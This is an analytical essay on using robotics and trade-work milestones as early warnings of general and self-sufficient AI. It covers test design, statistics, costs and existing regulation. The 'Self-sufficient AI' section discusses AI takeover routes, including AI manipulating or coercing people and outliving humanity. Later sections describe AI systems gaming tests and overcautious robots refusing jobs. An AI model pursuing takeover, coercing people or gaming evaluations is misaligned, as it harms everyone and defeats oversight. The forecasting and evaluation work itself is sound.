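Whether a physical milestone comes before general AI also depends on how general AI is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves out motor skills and touch because it aims to measure "the capabilities of the mind rather than the quality of its actuators". *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) says that a system could score 95% on its scale and still lack motor control, and that physical ability needs a separate assessment. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition also excludes physical work. Under these definitions, a first socket repair could come before general AI or decades after it, and as of 2026, "after" looks more likely.

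*Physical AI* (2026) sets a different goal, "physical artificial general intelligence", which must act effectively "across tasks, environments, and embodiments" and learn new skills without being redesigned for each one. A system like that could certainly replace a socket, so by definition this milestone must come before general AI of this kind or at the same time, which means it may give no advance warning.

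OpenAI's definition falls in between. It describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so the answer depends on the word "most". A reader of Newman's newsletter Second Thoughts notes that more than a quarter of American GDP comes from industries that rely heavily on physical labour. If AI could do none of that quarter, it would have to outperform people at about two-thirds of everything else to cover half the total. It could therefore meet OpenAI's definition without being able to do physical work. Two forecasters could both predict "AGI by 2030" and still disagree about whether robots must be able to do a plumber's job first.

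### Self-sufficient AI

Physical milestones may be more useful as a warning of what Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population than of general capability. She proposed this target in early 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Such a population includes AI systems and the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them. Together, they could keep making more copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to house the chips. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had earlier suggested a similar working definition of AGI.

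Self-sufficiency matters to the risk of AI takeover because AIs that killed everyone before they could run their own power plants would also destroy themselves. An AI that wanted to cause human extinction and survive it would need robots or other machines that could do trade work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* notes more broadly that many routes to AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure.

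However, AIs could take over without being self-sufficient. Cotra thinks they might keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks, or get what they need by manipulating or coercing some people. She therefore also wants to track how many people the AI supply chain needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. If the number fell to a few thousand, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. Lee doubts it could fall that low because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. A mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody on site.

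Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Both expect an intermediate stage in which AI directs people who wear cameras and earpieces, and Lee says this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, similarly imagines superintelligent AI coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Anyone waiting for the first robot electrician would miss this stage, because people would still do the physical work, using the AI's knowledge of the trade.

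### The trades a robot economy would need

Binder's analysis suggests which physical work matters most for this kind of warning. It uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what 402 industries buy from one another. Binder replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy must also produce, and calculates that physical output could double roughly every year if everything were reinvested.

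The workforce would be overwhelmingly industrial, building factories and power plants, machining metal, assembling equipment, processing materials and running excavators and cranes. Doctors, lawyers, babysitters, cooks and cleaners would not affect the growth rate. In a count by O∗NET activity, about a third of this economy's labour would be in tasks that need movement and dexterity. More than half would be in tasks that need no body or are not needed at all. About 50% of the manual work would be in factories, 32% outdoors and 18% in occupations that install, maintain and repair equipment. That 18% is about 6% of all the labour, and it is the part most like the socket repair.

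Coffee, laundry and bed-making are therefore poor warnings of self-sufficient AI, because a robot-run industry could grow without any of them. Even the socket repair may test the wrong kind of electrical work. Binder expects that once the workers are machines, factories will no longer be designed around human hands, and tools will be mounted directly on robot arms. Robots could then swap whole modules in new buildings designed for them, without ever learning to deal with short wires in a forty-year-old wall box. So AI could become self-sufficient before robots can do repairs in old houses. A robot that could repair a power station without human help would be a much more direct warning.

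Repairing industrial machines also requires knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and that future systems may be able to work out the rest by experiment.

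### Would AI that does knowledge work soon solve robotics?

If highly capable robots would soon follow general AI capability, the order might hardly matter. Newman once wrote that they will arrive "within a few years at most" after AI can handle most knowledge work. Asked to defend this in Second Thoughts, he gave three reasons: robot software was already improving through the methods behind language models, capable AI would speed that up, and investors would put in much more money once the goal looked close. He also called his argument "handwaving".

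Two years ago there was little evidence either way, but there is some now. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes robot stations that each have their own coding agent, an AI that writes and runs programs. The agent resets the scene, runs the robot's control program, checks the result and revises the program. The agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. Unlike a plumbing repair, these are short jobs that a machine can reset and check by itself.

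Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, built a similar system and found that robot tools fail so often that the controlling agent has to keep measuring how well each one works. On the one series of models Yu measured, the system did not choose better versions than a person would have. AI can therefore take over much of the labour of robot research before it improves on the researchers' judgement.

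A more direct route would be for general AI to operate robots itself. Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and learning on the job, so it could learn to operate a machine as people do. A comment under the Inference Magazine article similarly argues that if people can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot in hours, a much more intelligent machine should manage too. The general models that controlled robots in 2026 partly support this, since they handled unfamiliar tasks better than trained robot models did but were less precise.

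Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that learning methods transfer well, even though trained models generalise poorly. The method behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on one could not play the other. AI that became very good at AI research might therefore find a method that learns a job from as little experience as a person needs. For each job, 1,000 people wearing cameras could record 300 years of work in four months. Forethought guesses that AI would then automate most work in competitive industries within a year. This guess may hold for office work, but cameras don't record the forces a tradesperson uses.

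Cotra expects the same order in a later Planned Obsolescence post. She thinks that within a couple of years AI research could continue without people, and that about three years later people would stop being useful to it. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn physical skills, and the remaining work would mostly be manufacturing and installing enough machines.

The claim is weakest for hardware. Inference Magazine describes projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, to develop artificial muscles and touch-sensitive skin. AI could suggest materials and sensor layouts, but someone would still have to test whether the skin survives a month of hard use. Lee's comparison with Waymo is also a fair warning, since nobody could predict how long the company would take to get from handling 99% of situations to 99.99%.

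"Within a few years" is therefore plausible for tasks that existing arms can physically do, but much less plausible for work that depends on touch. Even Binder expects robot output to take a few years to reach tens of millions, but this delay is less reassuring than it seems because a milestone requires only one robot.

### How much notice would there be?

If robots lack only a good controller, many physical milestones could be reached at about the same time, because one controller could run many kinds of machine. Something similar has already happened on a small scale with Holson's chores. A forecaster who planned to track the socket, valve and breaker panel tasks as successive milestones might see all three completed within a few months, after AI had already reached general capability in office work.

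*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect more warning of physical milestones. The study collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI did on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from O∗NET. Progress was mostly gradual and broad, with little sign of abrupt jumps on narrow groups of tasks. If robots improve in the same way, success rates will rise visibly before anyone declares a milestone passed. But broad progress can also mean that many tasks reach the same pass mark at about the same time, so someone who records only first successes could still be surprised. The study also covers no manual work.

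The tasks may also have different obstacles. Better software might soon let robots wire an open breaker panel, while feeding a cable through a closed wall requires better touch sensors. Lee expects robots to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs and people to keep the rest for a long time. If so, the last milestones would be spread over many years. Lee suggests watching humanoids. If they replace workers in more and more jobs, the remaining human share could disappear within about a decade, but fast progress in specialised robots alone would suggest that people are still needed.

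### What each milestone could still precede

| Milestone | Could still come before | May come after |
|---|---|---|
| A practised chore, done reliably in strangers' homes | Household robots that many people can buy | AI that can do most remote work |
| An unfamiliar repair in an occupied house | General capability that includes physical work, and large job losses in the trades | AI that can do most remote work, and possibly self-sufficient AI |
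| Repairing industrial equipment with nobody on site | Self-sufficient AI and rapid growth of robot-run industry | AI that can do its own research |
| Unskilled people doing trade work on an AI's live instructions | Robots doing the same work, and a takeover that relies on human hands | Coaching through simple jobs, which chatbots already do |

An AI takeover could come before any of these if AI kept enough people working for it. Cotra also sees a route to self-sufficiency that does not need better robots. Superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves from common materials. Lee thinks developing these machines could take decades. If it happened sooner, AI could become self-sufficient before robots reached physical milestones such as repairing a socket.

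## How would a working set of indicators be put together?

AI might run its own factories before any robot can handle repairs in an old house, so a forecaster who waits for one particular repair may be watching for the wrong thing. It makes more sense to choose the event to forecast, then work out which abilities lead up to it, and then pick tasks that would reveal those abilities. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) offers a method for the first part of this, and calls early warning signs "canaries" after the birds that miners used to detect bad air.

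### Mapping which abilities unlock others

Cremer and Whittlestone's method begins by collecting milestones from experts, who should answer only from their daily work. Machine-learning researchers are not authorities on general intelligence, but they can say where current methods fail, and psychologists can say which human abilities machines still lack. Each limitation they identify becomes a milestone.

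The experts then draw a map in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. The canaries are the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks on the only route to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with high-level machine intelligence, AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. As milestones, they used 34 limitations drawn from earlier interviews with 25 experts. They identified three candidate canaries from the map. The first was a way of representing knowledge that lets a system break ideas into parts and attach symbols to the parts. The second was a flexible memory that can store, reuse and revise information. The third was the ability to reason about things not visible in a scene, such as a person's intentions.

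They drew this map themselves, without the experts, so it is weak evidence about AI. Another problem has become clearer since 2021. They guessed that the first canary underlies grammar and mathematical reasoning. AI now has both, but nobody can say whether it reached the canary first, because they gave no test for it.

Cremer and Whittlestone also warn that a wrong map could direct attention and money to the wrong research, and that a good one could speed up AI by showing developers what to work on. They note that someone has to choose the event beforehand. They still prefer a rough map to none, since without one each scholar relies on a private guess, and they would accept some false alarms to avoid missing a real warning.

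The method also assumes a useful delay between the canary and the event. In 2020 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed canaries that included, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, fully autonomous driving and systems that can answer complex questions in conversation. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that such signs help only if they appear well before general AI. Driverless taxis and capable chatbots have since arrived, but general capability has not, so at least these two canaries gave some warning.

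The choice of experts affects which indicators are proposed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews in which researchers were asked what would change their minds. Of the milestones in 22 transcripts, the most concrete were about coding. That suits a study of automated research, but a set of indicators for trade work would need input from electricians and plumbers as well as roboticists.

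In a rough version of such a map, noticing that a step has failed might have many outgoing arrows, because correcting errors, finishing long jobs, finding faults and knowing when to stop all depend on it. Judging force through a tool might lead to tightening terminals, sealing pipe joints and feeding cable through walls, and reaching the work in an unfamiliar house might be a bottleneck for nearly every repair. Nobody can observe these abilities directly, so each one still needs a task that reveals it.

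### One indicator from start to finish

One example is the electrician's task "Connect wires to circuit breakers, transformers, or other components," narrowed to adding a breaker to a house's electrical panel. Everything in the table is illustrative, and a real designer might choose different numbers.

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Job | Add one breaker and connect a new circuit whose cable already reaches the panel |
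| Standard | Canada's criteria for undamaged insulation and unstrained wires, with figures from the panel's maker and one named edition of the electrical code |
| Sites | 20 occupied houses, which a lottery picks from a pool of 200 |
| Practice | At most ten hours of recordings of panels, breakers, sockets and switches |
| Planted faults | Eight of the 20 houses |
| Help | Questions to the householder only |
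| Examiners | Two licensed electricians with no financial tie to the developer |
| Pass mark | At least 15 houses, with no dangerous act in any of them |

The developer hands over a frozen copy of the model before the lottery that selects the houses, and publishes how many hours of home-repair recordings its pretraining contained. Each house leaves the pool after one use, because the robot's cameras will have recorded it. Every attempt counts, including those that end because a motor overheats.

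The cables feeding the main switch stay live throughout, so an examiner stops the attempt and records a dangerous act if the robot reaches for a conductor it has not tested. When the robot finishes a job, the examiners open the panel, measure how tight the screws are and look for nicked wires.

The planted faults test whether the robot notices problems. In one house the voltage tester might have a flat battery, so a careful robot would try it on a known live point before trusting a reading of zero. In another the new cable might be too short to connect without strain. In two houses the job should be impossible to finish safely, perhaps because the insulation is scorched, and the right answer is to stop and explain why. Stopping without good reason counts as a failure, because otherwise an overcautious robot could score well by refusing jobs.

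Examiners can also test for leaked information. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes test items with a deliberately wrong "correct" answer, which honest reasoning should never produce. A system that gives this answer is investigated. In the breaker test, five identical unlabelled cables could enter the panel, so that only a measurement shows which is the new one. A robot that picks without measuring has a one-in-five chance of being right, and a one-in-125 chance of being right in three houses out of three. The paper warns that a suspicious result doesn't prove cheating, since a badly made item can also produce one, and that a selective cheat may avoid detection.

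The rule on help is the hardest to enforce. Many robots depend on a model running in a distant data centre, and an examiner in a kitchen cannot see whether a person has taken over remotely. The safest solution is to run the model on computers that the examiners control, but companies may refuse because the model is their most valuable property.

### What a pass mark can show

If a robot fails a share f of the time, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The largest f that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

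f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Twenty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 14% (the approximation gives 15%). Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure.

Even a 99% success rate is a modest standard for a machine that works all day. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day at that rate makes 100 mistakes.

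A clean-run rule can also fail good robots. One that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance. Allowing two failures raises the second robot's chance of passing to 97%, but the test then needs 628 trials to support the same claim.

The 15-out-of-20 mark tests something easier to establish, whether the robot can usually do the job in an unfamiliar house. A robot that succeeds half the time would reach the mark in about 2% of such tests, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would reach it in 99%. That is enough for a warning of general capability, because the forecaster wants to know what machines can do. The 299 trials are for someone deciding whether to let a robot into a home.

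Repeated attempts make even the easier mark less reliable. If ten companies each enter a robot that succeeds half the time, there is a 19% chance that one or more of the robots will succeed in at least 15 of the 20 houses. A second round in 20 new houses for any robot that passes would address this, because such a robot would pass both rounds only about once in 2,300 tries.

### What it would cost

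Suppose the test costs $1,500 per house, a guess meant to cover the examiners, a payment to the householder and an electrician to restore the panel. A round of 20 houses would then cost $30,000, and 299 houses about $450,000. A large robotics company could easily pay either amount, but it should not choose the examiners, so a public body or a group of insurers would have to manage the money.

Stopping early saves the most, because only good robots need the full set of trials. The result of a round is settled at the sixth failure, which a robot that succeeds only 20% of the time would usually reach after seven or eight houses. Under the clean-run rule, a 90% reliable robot would on average fail within the first ten trials.

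Examiners can also test the lethal step separately from the rest of the job. Checking 299 salvaged panels for voltage on a workbench, at ten minutes each, would take about 50 hours. These tests would not measure performance in cramped cupboards or bad lighting, so some checks should still take place in houses.

Running several attempts in each house saves less effort than it seems to, because results from the same house tend to be correlated. Suppose the examiners run five attempts in each of 60 houses, 300 in total, and results within a house have a correlation of 0.5. The usual formula divides the number of attempts by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 300 attempts would be worth roughly 100 independent ones.

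### From easy to hard, and across trades

One indicator can mislead in too many ways, so a forecaster needs several. The six tasks below run roughly from easy to hard, and the same robot, running the same model, would have to attempt all of them.

| Task | Trade | Could special machinery pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a socket that someone has already found to be faulty | Electrical | Yes, a device that clamps onto the wall might |
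| Add a breaker, with planted faults | Electrical | It could make the connection but probably not recognise the faults |
| Ease a door that sticks in an old frame | Carpentry | Unlikely, since each door sticks in its own way |
| Fit a shut-off valve to old pipework | Plumbing | Unlikely in a crowded cupboard |
| Find out why a heating system has stopped, then repair it or explain why not | Heating | No |
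| Do a manual task drawn that morning from the thousands in O∗NET | Any | No, because nobody would have time to build the machine |

The first indicator a machine passes will probably be the least informative. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky explained that people are unsure how much intelligence each task needs and how easily a machine can cheat at it, so the first impressive tasks that machines complete are those people have misjudged most. With six indicators, the first one passed is likely to have a shortcut that its designers missed. A second pass in a different trade should change a forecast much more.

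A robot that passes only the socket test may be no more than a useful product. If it passes both electrical tests and fails the rest, it has probably learned from a large stock of electrical recordings, which matters to electricians but is weak evidence of general capability. If it succeeds in the 12 ordinary houses but fails in the eight with planted faults, its manual skill would be ahead of its judgement. Employers might then use it in new buildings, where there are fewer surprises.

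Two extra runs of each test would help explain a failure. In one, a skilled person operates the same robot remotely, which helps show whether the software or the hardware is at fault. In the other, an untrained person does the job by following the AI's live instructions, which shows whether the AI knows the trade well enough to direct people.

### How the tests could go bad

Publishing the rules gives companies a reason to train for them. The ten-hour limit depends on honest reporting, since a team could record 5,000 hours of panel work under a vaguer heading. Examiners could ask to search the training data, and could add an unannounced job of similar difficulty from another trade. If a robot completes 90% of panels but only 10% of the comparison jobs, the team has probably practised more than it reported.

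Borderline results will cause arguments, such as whether a robot fails if it asks the householder 30 questions, or if it does perfect work but scratches the wall. Holson and Brooks each judge their own lists, which is quick but requires everyone else to trust them. A panel could instead publish rulings on hypothetical borderline cases before the first test and release the unedited video afterwards. Forecasters could also write down in advance how much each result would change their forecasts, which would make it harder to decide later that the task had been easy all along.

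The tests will also go out of date, sometimes without anyone noticing. *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of measuring the share of open requests on a public software project that AI could resolve. AI removes the requests it can do from the queue, so the share stays near zero however good AI becomes. If robots take over simple panel work, a pool based on the jobs electricians still do would likewise get harder every year. One safeguard is to have human electricians work in a few of the houses in each round. If they start taking longer or failing more often, the pool has become harder.

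### Would anyone heed the warning?

Yudkowsky's essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

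Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. Yudkowsky argues that no AI result will have that effect, because every result is open to dispute. People mostly concluded from Deep Blue's victory that chess was easier than they had thought, and many would conclude the same about wiring from the first robot electrician.

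Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. That forecast was safe, since Rivière and Denain still listed nearly full dishwashers as an unsolved problem in early 2026. The other named a high score on a language test. Within months a paper reported about 70% on it, up from 50% to 60% at the time of the panel.

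Yudkowsky concluded that people should not wait for an alarm. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his warning that those who do will act "too late to help much, in the best case".

Grace (2021), who led the surveys of AI researchers, agrees that embarrassment suppresses caution but doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people waited until someone in a vest told them to go. Grace thinks the painful noise plays some part, but that a big reason people leave is that an authority requires it. Authorities write that rule long before any fire, when caution does not look like panic. People could build an alarm for AI in the same way.

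Grace also argues that concern usually grows in steps, without a single decisive moment. A few researchers worried about the ozone layer before a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences supported them and several countries banned the chemicals responsible. Worries about genetic engineering similarly spread before scientists met at Asilomar to discuss them. Grace offers these cases tentatively, from a quick reading of the history.

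At least one roboticist has had a similar change of view. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, on when robots will be part of daily life. Three years ago Tan would have said "probably not in my lifetime". A year later the estimate was perhaps ten years, and now it is five to ten, with no agreed milestone marking either change.

Grace's account is more useful for designing indicators, because people can build an alarm by attaching a written plan to a test. One person announcing an emergency achieves less. The post *It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to declare that general AI was close. Its author soon retracted it, still standing by the forecast but no longer believing that an alarm would lead to a coordinated effort.

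But there may not be time for concern to build gradually. Governments had years to argue about the ozone layer, whereas one new robot model could pass several tests in a few months. Planners need to write more of the response in advance when they expect less notice.

### Rules that already exist for robots

Governments have started to restrict robots, though mostly for reasons unrelated to how much of a person's work the robots can do. *US moves to curb Chinese humanoid robots* (Li, 2026) reports that Washington acted in July over national security and data privacy. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) describes China's draft ethics standard for humanoids, which calls for tamper-proof identification and a one-click switch to turn off a robot's emotional behaviour.

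China's new export rules come closest to a capability trigger. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026), exporters will need a licence from 29 December for legged or wheeled robots that weigh at least 80 kilograms with the battery. Other triggers include speed, jumping, climbing, and working at 55°C or above or at −30°C or below. These limits are easy to measure, but they describe a robot's body. Unitree's R1 humanoid weighs less than 30 kilograms, so it would stay under the weight limit even if it learned to rewire a house. The rules also cover some joints and software, including systems for training robot models, and those controls might still apply to the R1.

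AI companies measure physical skills more directly. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with no robotics expertise programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls, and the team with access to Claude finished its tasks in about half the time. Anthropic has since tested whether its models can do such work without people. *Project Pilot*, which had models fly a drone to find and follow a target, says that models are on track to use off-the-shelf robots nearly as easily as software tools. But Anthropic does not appear to have named a robot result that would make it change its plans.

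Google DeepMind checks its robot models for safe operation. For Gemini Robotics On-Device, Google DeepMind (2026) tracked collisions, quality of movement and performance in unfamiliar conditions, mostly with stationary two-armed robots. A separate framework for severe risks ties the company's actions to levels of capability in fields such as cyber-attacks. For the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, its staff worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in a major attack and how far AI could reduce it. Physical work does not appear to be one of the framework's fields, but the same method would suit it. Analysts could list the steps in keeping a power station running, count the people each step needs, and update the count as robots improve.

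A plan tied to the six tests could start small. If a robot passed the breaker test in two consecutive rounds, the body that funds apprenticeships might have three months to review how many electricians it trains. If robots passed in three trades, AI companies could be required to let outside examiners test their next robot model before release. Cremer and Whittlestone would add a public discussion that includes the people most affected, who here are tradespeople and householders. A false alarm would take up a few meetings and some examiners' time, so the plan could tolerate several.
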